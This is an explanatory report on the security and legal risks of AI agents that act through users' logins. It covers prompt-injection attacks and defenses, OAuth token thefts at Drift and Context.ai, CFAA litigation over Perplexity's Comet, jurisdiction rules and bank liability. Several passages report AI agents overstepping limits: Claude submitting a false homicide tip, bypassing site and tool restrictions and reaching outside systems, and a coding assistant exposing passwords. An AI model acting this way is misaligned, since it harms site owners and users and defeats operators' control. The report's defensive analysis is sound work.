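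If the browser runs logged out, as OpenAI's cloud browser did at first, the agent can't misuse accounts through it. But ShadowLeak didn't need a browser login, because Deep Research took the data from a connected mailbox. To get the full benefit of logging out, the employee would also have to disconnect her mailbox while the agent reads pages from strangers, and then it could not look for her receipts.

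Checking models are the best-measured defense. Anthropic tested its browser safeguards for Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker that had 100 tries per scenario. The older safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones brought it to 1.4%. Auto mode cut the rate for Fable 5 from 6.04% to 0.09%. But in a test of agents that operate a whole graphical desktop, the probes lowered Fable 5's rate only from 2.50% to 1.93%. With the probes, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.07%, or two successes in 2,800 tries.

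Radware recommends a related check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request. Radware considers removing hidden text from emails beforehand useful but much less effective. In the hotel errand, the check could easily flag an attempt to share the employee's whole Google Drive. It would be less likely to catch a forged receipt that made the agent claim the wrong amount, because she did ask it to file a claim. The designs that limit an agent's authority from the start would at least cap that claim at 400 euros.

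## Stolen tokens and agents that exceeded their authority

ShadowLeak and PleaseFix depended on misleading an agent, but an attacker who breaks into the company that holds the agent's credentials does not need to. In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens from one supplier's AI chat agent to copy records from hundreds of companies, and a similar theft in 2026 gave an attacker a way into the web-hosting company Vercel. In other 2026 incidents, an AI agent used its access in a way its operator had not intended, without any thief involved.

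### Tokens from a sales chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It is owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers connected Drift through OAuth to other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. Drift's servers therefore held tokens for all of these customers.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, traced the theft to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. An intruder had access to that account from March to June 2025, and nobody yet knew how they had got in when The Hacker News (2025) reported this. The intruder then entered Drift's environment in Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens, according to a Salesloft statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft: GitHub Account Breach Was Ground Zero in Drift Campaign*.

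Most of the dates for what followed come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report from Google's threat-intelligence group (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The rest come from Krebs on Security (2025) and SecurityWeek.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 to 18 August | The thieves use Drift's tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
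| 9 August | They use tokens for a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens; Salesloft asks customers to reconnect but doesn't mention a theft |
| 26 August | Google makes the theft public |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token stored in Drift or connected to it may be compromised, and reports cancelling the Drift Email tokens |
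| 7 September | The connection between Salesforce and Salesloft resumes |

Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 organizations the theft may have affected. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were among them.

The tokens gave access to far more than a chat agent on a sales page would seem to need. The thieves exported records of customers, sales and staff accounts, along with support cases. Larsen and colleagues think the thieves mainly wanted more credentials, because they searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. Support cases can contain credentials because customers sometimes paste a key into a message when they ask for help. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in its stolen data. It saw no suspicious activity with any of them and replaced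 them all. According to a Cloudflare briefing (2025), the thieves had reached only the text fields of its support cases, but customers may have written secrets there.

The thieves had refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so expiry alone was unlikely to stop them. Salesforce and Salesloft stopped them by cancelling the tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known export. They could do this in one operation because all the tokens belonged to one registered application. If the customers had given Drift their passwords instead, each company would have had to change its own password.

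Disclosure was slower. Customers learned from the alert of 20 August that they should reconnect Drift, but had no reason to look for exposed keys in their support cases until Google's report six days later. Cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable an Amazon key that the thieves had already copied from a support case. In its report, Google repeated Salesloft's view that the theft had affected only customers who used Salesforce, and corrected this two days later.

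The Drift Email theft did much less damage. Larsen and colleagues write that the thief could reach only the mailboxes specifically connected to Drift. If administrators had granted Drift access to every mailbox, the same theft would have exposed them all.

The thieves deleted the query jobs they had run, but Salesforce's logs remained intact. Google advised companies to check those logs for unusual activity by the Drift connection's own user. Companies could therefore use the logs to tell Drift apart from their human staff, unlike on the expense site, where the employee and her agent look the same. It was harder to tell Drift apart from a thief holding its tokens, and investigators had to rely on clues such as the network addresses the requests came from.

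Salesloft later reported on its trust page that it had replaced tokens, passwords and other secrets, improved its logging, shortened sessions on its internal systems and cut privileges to the minimum each function needs.

### One employee's "Allow All"

The theft that led to the Vercel breach started at Context.ai, a small AI company. In June 2025, the company had released an office suite whose AI agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications through an outside service. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes the suite as a consumer product, separate from what the company sells to businesses.

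Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee signed up for Context.ai's product with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai, Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee approve such a broad grant in the company's Google Workspace. Context.ai has an interest in pointing this out, but an administrator can restrict which outside applications staff may connect.

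Trend Micro, a security company, dates the start of the intrusion to about February 2026, when the Lumma Stealer malware infected Context.ai. In March Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the consumer product down. In April it realised, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

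Shutting down an application's servers does not cancel the tokens that other services have issued to it. Google would have kept accepting a stolen token until it expired or someone revoked it, and Context.ai doesn't mention revoking its users' tokens in March. Doing so might have prevented the Vercel breach, unless the attacker was already inside Vercel. Neither company's statement gives the date of entry.

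With access from Context.ai, the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then the employee's Vercel account. According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker used that account to get into internal systems and decrypt some customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. They often include API keys and database passwords. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which protects its value from being read back later. The attacker got variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

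One Vercel employee gave access to a tool the company had not bought, and this eventually exposed secrets belonging to Vercel's customers. Vercel limited the damage in some respects. It checked with GitHub, Microsoft and others that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes, which many other companies build into their products. It also searched its logs, which recorded when someone read an environment variable, and found a small number of further victims and a few compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to this attack.

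Such logs record which account read a secret, but the attacker was using the employee's own account. Vercel judged the attacker highly sophisticated based on their speed and knowledge of its systems. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026, almost six months after its first bulletin.

Vercel warned customers that deleting a project, or even their whole account, would not remove the risk, because a copied key still works on the system it belongs to. A few weeks after Vercel closed its incident, the same problem affected a service unrelated to agents. On 19 November, after attacks on Norwegian energy companies, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Azure API Management, which companies use to run their APIs. KBY Technologies' *Azure API Management CVE-2026-139934 Added to CISA’s Exploited List* stresses that the fix does not invalidate credentials that attackers have already stolen, so customers still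 have to replace them.

### Secrets that belong to the application

An attacker may also be able to impersonate the application itself by stealing the secret it received at registration. Many workplace services let an application use that secret to obtain tokens for itself, with no user present, so anyone who finds the secret can do the same.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) reported that attackers were using AI agents to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. The attackers' agents then used the applications to act inside the affected organizations.

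Such a secret is not tied to any one person, so changing an employee's password has no effect on it. The organization has to replace the secret, and it may not know that a developer left a copy in some code. The attacker can reach whatever the administrator allowed the application to reach, which may be a single calendar or every mailbox in the company. As with Drift, the logs name the application, so the thief's activity looks like that of the legitimate software.

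### Many users' keys at one provider

A hosted agent's provider necessarily gathers credentials from many customers. Suppose 700 organizations each keep their own tokens, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in during a year. On average, 700 × 0.01 = 7 of them will lose their tokens each year. If a single provider keeps all 700 sets and has the same 1% chance of a break-in, the average is still seven, but each year there is a 99% chance that no tokens are stolen and a 1% chance that all 700 organizations lose theirs at once.

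The provider can probably afford better security than most of its customers, which would lower the average, but it is also a far more rewarding target, which would raise it. There is no good data on which effect is larger. In a review of its security work, Microsoft reported that malicious links accounted for 52% of the attack activity it saw in AI workloads on its Azure cloud, and abuse of identities and credentials for 10%, which suggests that attackers put most of their effort into other methods than credential abuse. But those shares count attempts, and a single success can yield a great deal, as the theft at Drift showed.

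Running the agent on one's own computer avoids the shared store. A self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw, an open-source program, keeps its credentials on a machine its owner controls, so an attacker has to break into each machine separately. Malware can do that automatically. The same Microsoft review describes "s1ngularity", malware that searched for secrets using AI command-line tools already installed on its victims' computers. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. People who run their own agents also have no provider to investigate for them or warn everyone at once.

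The thefts from Drift and Context.ai involved OAuth tokens. A company that runs remote browsers also holds session cookies, and a theft of those would be harder to clean up. After the Drift theft, Salesforce could find every affected token because each was linked to the application's registration. A copied cookie belongs to an ordinary login, so each website would have to work out which sessions had come from the provider. Sites that record the Web Bot Auth signatures of OpenAI's cloud browser could identify its sessions more easily. If sessions were bound to a key in the provider's hardware, stolen cookies would stop working within minutes.

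If someone stole the employee's mail token and expense-site cookie from such a provider, she could not start cancelling them until the provider told her. Context.ai took about a month to discover that tokens had been stolen.

### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents of unintended actions by its model Claude, none of which involved theft. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a site had put behind a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

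Only some of these cases involve an agent misusing access it legitimately had. Claude needed no special permission to submit a public form, since anyone can fill one in, but it should have known not to. Running commands on someone else's server went further, because nobody had given Claude that access.

The form submission that drew the most attention was a homicide tip to a police department. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a wire story, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

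The police had little chance of discovering on their own that a model had written the tip, because nothing in the form identified Claude. The evidence was in Anthropic's records of the model's actions. A signed-in agent creates the opposite problem, because whatever it submits arrives under its user's name.

Anthropic called the October cases much less severe than four it had disclosed earlier, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its released products.

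Detection took months even though Anthropic had complete transcripts. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

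These logs were far better than those of an ordinary website or employer, because they recorded what the model did at each step and there was no human user whose actions could be confused with the model's. Even so, nobody found the fourth incident for about seven months, because nobody had searched the right part of the logs. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October. This kind of restriction works even if nobody has noticed the problem.

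All of these incidents happened in Anthropic's tests and internal work. They show that a capable model sometimes goes beyond what its operator intended with no attacker involved, but not how often agents do this in customers' accounts.

### Passwords in a coding assistant's output

Coding assistants work close to credentials because developers' computers are full of them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which an assistant could not find its configuration file, read all the environment variables on the computer instead, and exposed live passwords. The report also describes ten sessions in which an assistant repeatedly read whole configuration files, exposing passwords for production systems and tokens for human-resources software.

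The assistant needed at most one setting but took everything stored where it expected to find that setting. A broker that supplied only that value would have kept the others out of its reach. Udinmwen attributes the repetition partly to the assistant's lack of memory between sessions, so a warning in one had no effect in the next. A lasting rule in the assistant's instructions might have helped, but limiting its access to the files would have been more reliable.

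If the assistant's model runs on a provider's servers, any password the assistant reads leaves the computer with the rest of the conversation and may remain in a transcript. The developer then has to treat that password as stolen, even if no outsider ever sees it. The computer's logs may not show whether the assistant or the developer read the password, because an assistant usually runs under the developer's account.

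## Whose access it is, and under which country's law

When an agent works through its user's login, the website's records may name only the user. Judges then have to decide whether the user or the company that runs the agent accessed the account. If the company did, and the website had told it not to, the company may have broken an anti-hacking law even though the user gave it permission.

### The users agreed and Facebook did not

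Power Ventures ran a website that showed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. In December 2008 it ran a promotion that rewarded users for bringing in others, and its software caused Facebook to send messages to those users' friends. Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its network address. Power switched to other addresses to continue.

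Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and lets victims sue. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power had violated the act. Before Facebook sent its cease-and-desist letter, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough. After that, it needed Facebook's permission too. The judges compared Power to a man who has a friend's permission to fetch jewellery from the friend's safe deposit box but walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank may ban him from the building even though the friend gave him permission.

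The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Power lost because it continued after Facebook told it directly to stop. According to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day, a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users shared their credentials voluntarily.

### Amazon sues Perplexity

Nobody had applied that rule to an AI agent until Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop for its user. By Amazon's account, the two companies had already argued about Perplexity's shopping agents before Comet existed. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had agreed to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until they agreed on terms, but had then changed course. The letter also accused Perplexity of passing Comet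 off as Google Chrome.

Amazon filed its complaint on 4 November. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. In September, by the same account, Amazon twice told Perplexity's chief executive that Comet was not authorized. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes the complaint, which makes a comparison with a burglar and argues that it makes no difference that the trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick".

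Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising, and that shoppers' credentials were stored on their own devices, never on Perplexity's servers (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon does have a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells advertising on its shopping pages and has its own shopping agents.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case goes on. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered the case.

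Two outside groups, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, also filed arguments in April, warning that Amazon's reading of the law would chill journalism and research (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026).

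### Why the appeals court reversed

On 4 August 2026, three judges unanimously vacated the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The opinion, by Smith (2026), rests on the word "access" and leaves open whether Amazon's refusal counted.

The Supreme Court has defined access in this context as entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorization, and "whoever" means a person or a company. Smith therefore ruled out the agent itself as the "whoever": "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". The remaining question was whether Perplexity had used that tool to enter Amazon's computers.

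The court looked at how data moved between the user's computer, Amazon and Perplexity. When a user asks Comet to find something on Amazon, the browser on her computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next, and the browser carries them out. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were directing everything and that their autonomous decisions belonged to Perplexity. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout. The judges accepted that Perplexity might receive screenshots and send instructions, but held that this did not by itself amount to accessing Amazon's servers, which the user had done with the agent's help.

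*Power Ventures* did not prevent this conclusion, because the court in that case assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on authorization. Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so on Amazon's reading a shopper who used Comet might herself face prosecution for helping Perplexity gain unauthorized access.

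The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. The judges thought Amazon's argument that Comet might pick a worse price or delivery option was too abstract. Amazon's security expert could not fully reproduce the risks he described, according to Perplexity, and none of his examples involved Amazon's site. The judges heard the case in June, before Zenity presented its attack on an Amazon shopper in August. But that attack used a different company's agent and would not have changed the court's main ground.

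Smith wrote that the ruling does "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It covers only "access" under the CFAA, as applied to Comet's dealings with Amazon on the evidence so far, and the court reached the same result under California's similar statute. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort, or whether, "on a different record or new facts", Perplexity might control the agent in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers. A footnote preserves Amazon's "ability to regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service".

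Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The lawsuit continues because the appeal concerned only the temporary order. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that accusation concerns the path the data took, and Amazon can prove it, it would undermine the fact on which the ruling rests.

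### When the provider's server contacts the site

When an employee's cloud-hosted agent opens her expense site in a remote browser, the request comes from a machine that the agent's provider runs, not from her laptop. The session cookie is on that machine too.

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September 2026. Each user gets a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own browser, in Meta's cloud. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), the machine stores the data and credentials for every service the user connects. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon blocked the agent within two weeks of its launch. Bishop (2026) broke the story on 20 September in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

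Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had written that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. These accounts can both be true, because a credential can be hidden from the model and still be stored on a machine in Meta's cloud. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) instead finds that they partly contradict each other.

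No court has decided whether the provider of a hosted agent "accesses" the sites the agent visits. The arguments below for each side are inferences from the two rulings and lawyers' commentary on them.

One argument for treating such a provider like Power Ventures is that it communicates directly with the site's servers. The Ninth Circuit stressed that Perplexity did not do this with Amazon's. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, concludes that designs that keep the user's device as the point of contact are less likely to raise CFAA problems, and that direct contact may lead to a different result. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* goes a little further and expects greater risk for agents that do not relay through the user's computer. The provider also chooses the network address, keeps the cookie, and may return to the site on a schedule while the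 user is asleep. Calling the agent a tool would not protect the provider, since the CFAA's "whoever" can be a company.

The other side can answer that the location of a computer should not decide who is using it. Companies already rent out remote desktops, and it would be odd to say that the rental company visits every website its customers open. Meta describes the Muse machine as the user's own dedicated computer. Eric Goldman, who teaches Internet law, makes a related comparison to the *Cablevision* case in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In that case, a company ran video recorders for its customers on its own premises, and the court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, though, and pressing "record" leaves much less to the machine than asking an agent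 to find a hotel receipt.

The rule of lenity also favors the provider. If a hosted agent's provider commits a crime by entering Amazon after a warning, a user who sent the agent there may have helped, which is the result the Ninth Circuit wanted to avoid. *Power Ventures* also involved a company running its own promotion, whereas an agent filing an expense claim is acting for its user. But the judges in 2016 based their ruling on Facebook's cease-and-desist letter, not on the promotion.

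Goldman finds support for website owners in an older case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce tickets and, as he reads the murky facts, relayed their requests through its own network addresses. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman thinks courts will now look closely at what an agent's provider does to help its users, and that past some undefined point the provider will count as the one acting.

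The connection argument seems stronger for now, at least in the Ninth Circuit, because the judges there treated the missing connection as the main fact and, as McCarthy notes while welcoming the ruling, did not overturn *Power Ventures*. A provider that keeps sending its remote browser to a site after a direct warning therefore takes a real legal risk, but the risk is much smaller before any warning. The employee's expense site has sent her agent's provider no letter, so under *Power Ventures* the provider could reasonably rely on her consent until it received one.

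This gives providers an incentive to disguise their agents. An agent that signs its requests, as OpenAI's cloud browser does, is easy for a site to recognise and refuse, while one that looks like an ordinary browser may never receive a warning. But if a site detects it, the disguise will look bad in court, as Amazon's pleadings against Perplexity illustrate.

### Terms of service

Constantin reports that Amazon told Muse users in a pop-up that an unapproved AI agent was breaking the store's conditions, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon did not mention hacking, and the quoted words identify the customers as the people who made the contract.

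A site that relies on its terms can close an account, cancel an order or sue the customer. Few retailers will want to sue their own shoppers, but they lose little by closing an account. Goldman asks how the Ninth Circuit's ruling affects Comet's users, since a site is more likely to pursue the user if a court holds her responsible for the access. He warns that if such terms were strictly enforced, people would have to research whether they may visit each service they use. He also sees why a company that has clearly refused an agent might expect the law to support it.

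Suing the agent's provider for breach of contract is harder, because the site has to show that the provider accepted the terms. LinkedIn won a contract claim against hiQ, a company that scraped public profiles. It lost its early CFAA arguments, but on remand the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. The firm lists unfair competition and trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's property, as further possible claims.

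The employee's company probably has a contract with the expense site's operator and a policy about sharing passwords. If either forbids outside agents, the company can discipline her for using one, even if no hacking law applies. If the company approves the agent but the expense site forbids it, the approval settles the matter only between her and the company, and the site can still block the agent.

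### Which governments can demand the session

Once the employee in Lisbon signs a remote browser in to the expense site, a government can seek her data from two companies. The expense site still has her claims, and the agent's provider now has a session cookie and any screenshots, files and conversation records that the product keeps.

American law reaches American companies wherever their servers are. In 2013 US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Dublin, and Microsoft refused. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the dispute. Under the act, a provider of communications or remote computing services has to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether it stores the data inside or outside the United States. A hosted agent that stores and processes data for the public probably counts as a remote computing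 service, although the definition dates from 1986.

Under the CLOUD Act, US officials still need the legal process that US law requires for each type of data, which for the contents of messages generally means a warrant from a judge. The act also lets a provider object on behalf of a foreign customer if disclosure would break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have.

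An official who obtains a live cookie, unlike one who obtains a stored email, could use it to enter the expense site and read everything there. The CLOUD Act covers disclosure by the provider but does not authorize investigators to sign in elsewhere with what the provider discloses, so they would normally need separate authority for that. Serving an order on the expense site would be simpler in any case.

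Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A provider that receives an American warrant without such a basis may have to break either American law or the GDPR, unless another ground in the GDPR permits the disclosure.

The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. A company in the EU can send data to an American firm that has joined the 2023 EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025, or it can use standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. These rules govern organizations that export data. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, a person who gives her own data directly to a foreign company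 is not making a "transfer". So if the employee signs up for an American agent privately, the transfer rules may not apply to what she types in, though the rest of the GDPR can still bind the provider because it offers its service to people in the EU. If her employer signs up for the same agent and connects staff accounts to it, the employer is exporting data and has to comply with the transfer rules.

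Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state send an order for electronic evidence directly to a provider's representative in another, who normally has ten days to answer. The regulation covers providers that offer services in the EU, wherever they keep the data. A judge must issue or approve any order for the contents of an account, and such orders are allowed only for offences of a certain seriousness.

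In China, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police and state security bodies lawfully collect data. It also forbids them to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval from the Chinese authorities. A company with servers or staff in China may have to give the Chinese government data that it cannot give US authorities without that approval. How often Chinese agencies use these powers against providers of AI services is not public.

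### Where providers say the browser runs

Some companies let customers choose where the browser runs. Browserbase, which rents cloud browsers to developers, offers regions in Oregon, Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore. Choosing Frankfurt keeps the browser in the EU and makes the agent look like a European visitor to the expense site, but an American company is still subject to the CLOUD Act.

The model may also run in a different country from the browser. Sheasha calls the user's virtual machine the system of record for everything the user puts into Muse, and adds that limited data leaves it for inference (running the model) and telemetry. A model needs some description of the page to decide where to click, so an agent could keep its cookies in one country and send descriptions of the employee's expense claims to another. Even Comet, which leaves the session on the user's computer, sends screenshots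 to Perplexity's servers, and these can show data from the user's accounts.

### Manus changes hands

Manus is an example of how quickly an agent's owner and legal jurisdiction can change after a user has signed in. Butterfly Effect, a startup with Chinese founders, released Manus, a general-purpose agent that works on virtual machines in the cloud, in March 2025. Later that year the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. In late December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, for a reported price of more than $2 billion, and that no Chinese ownership would remain.

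China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The headquarters had by then been outside China for most of a year, but the authorities evidently considered the company still within their jurisdiction.

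The order concerned ownership, not customers' data, and is no evidence that any government has read a Manus user's sessions. But someone who connected an account in the spring of 2025 gave access to a startup run largely from China. Nine months later the service was becoming part of an American company subject to the CLOUD Act, and four months after that China was trying to reverse the sale. None of this required the user to sign in again. When a business is sold, its stored cookies and refresh tokens usually pass to the new owner, and the mail service or expense site that issued them has no reason to notice.

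### Who pays when the agent had the bank login

Suppose the employee also gives the agent access to her bank account to pay a hotel bill, with a limit of 400 euros, and it pays 4,000. Some providers try to prevent this. OpenAI, for instance, requires the user to take over for transfers. If it happens anyway, who bears the loss depends mostly on whether the law counts the payment as authorized, which the United States and the EU approach differently.

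In the United States, Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers unauthorized transfers from consumer accounts. The customer loses at most $50 if she reports the loss or theft of her login within two business days of learning of it, and at most $500 if she takes longer. The bank must cover the rest. But if she fails to report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that lists it, she can lose everything taken after those 60 days. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized, and it cannot use its contract to take these protections away.

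A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the login to the person who made it, unless the customer had told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized. Under the official commentary on the rule, a customer who gives a login to a family member or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given. An agent's provider that received the password would seem to be in the same position as the co-worker.

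Treating the agent as the customer's tool does not improve her position. If the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet applied to payments, she would have made the transfer herself, so the same reasoning that protects the agent's provider from a hacking claim would leave her with the bank loss. No court has applied the ruling this way, and judges interpret "access" and "unauthorized transfer" under different statutes.

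The EU's rules are in PSD2, the directive that also opened bank accounts to licensed third parties. A payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. The bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer bears at most 50 euros of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or broke her security duties deliberately or through gross negligence. One of those duties is to keep her credentials safe. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and a record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough.

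A customer who gives an agent her password does so deliberately, so her bank has an obvious argument that she should bear the whole loss. Her best reply is that PSD2 allows for sharing access with other payment services, and its preamble warns banks against security terms that prevent this. That protects the use of licensed providers, so her case is weaker if the agent's provider has no licence. When the provider is licensed, the bank refunds her first and then recovers the money from the provider if the provider was at fault.

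European banks must also usually ask for a second proof of identity when a customer pays online, and link it to the amount and the payee. The employee would normally see "4,000 euros" on her phone before the money moved, and she would have consented even if she approved the payment without reading it.

| What happens | US consumer account | EU payment account |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays 4,000 when she allowed 400 | She probably bears the loss | She bears it if she confirmed the payment; otherwise the bank may argue that sharing the login broke her duties |
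| The agent follows a planted instruction and pays a stranger | Unsettled | Unsettled if she did not confirm it |
| A thief takes her login from the provider and uses it | The bank refunds her, apart from her limited share | The bank refunds her, less up to 50 euros, unless it proves a deliberate or grossly negligent breach |
| The agent pays after she has told the bank to stop accepting it | The bank bears the loss | The bank bears the loss, unless she acted fraudulently |

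The second row is the hardest. In guidance from 2021, the CFPB treated a transfer as unauthorized if a fraudster tricked the customer into revealing her login and then used it. In a prompt injection, the attacker never has the login but gets the agent to use it. The customer can argue that a stranger without authority started the transfer by fraud. The bank can answer that the request came from a provider she had chosen and given her password.

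The third row depends on her finding out about the theft. The 60 days under Regulation E run from the bank's statement, even if the provider hasn't noticed it yet. Noticing a theft can take weeks, as it did at Context.ai, so she should read the statement without waiting for the provider's email.

These protections apply to consumers. For a company account in the United States, commercial law can put the loss on the customer if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. In the EU, a bank and a business customer can agree to drop many of PSD2's liability rules. A company that gives an agent its banking login may therefore have much less protection than a person who does the same with a personal account.

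If the bank does not have to refund her, the employee can try to recover the money from the agent's provider, but providers' terms usually limit their liability. OpenAI's US terms of use have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which is $240 for a $20 monthly subscription. EU consumer law makes some such caps unenforceable, but she would have to bring the claim herself and prove what she had told the agent to do.

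## OAuth tokens that name the agent, 2025 and 2026

Account records that name only the employee are not enough to prove what she told her agent to do. Since early 2025, researchers and standards groups have proposed credentials that name the user and the agent separately and record what the user delegated. Most of these proposals build on OAuth.

### A delegation that the user signs

An early design came from South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It extends OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth through which an application learns who has signed in. The company that vouches for the user, as Google does behind a "sign in with Google" button, is the OpenID Provider. The user signs in there, registers her agent, and issues a delegation. The agent then carries three tokens:

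- The user's ID token, which OpenID Connect already uses, identifies the employee.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
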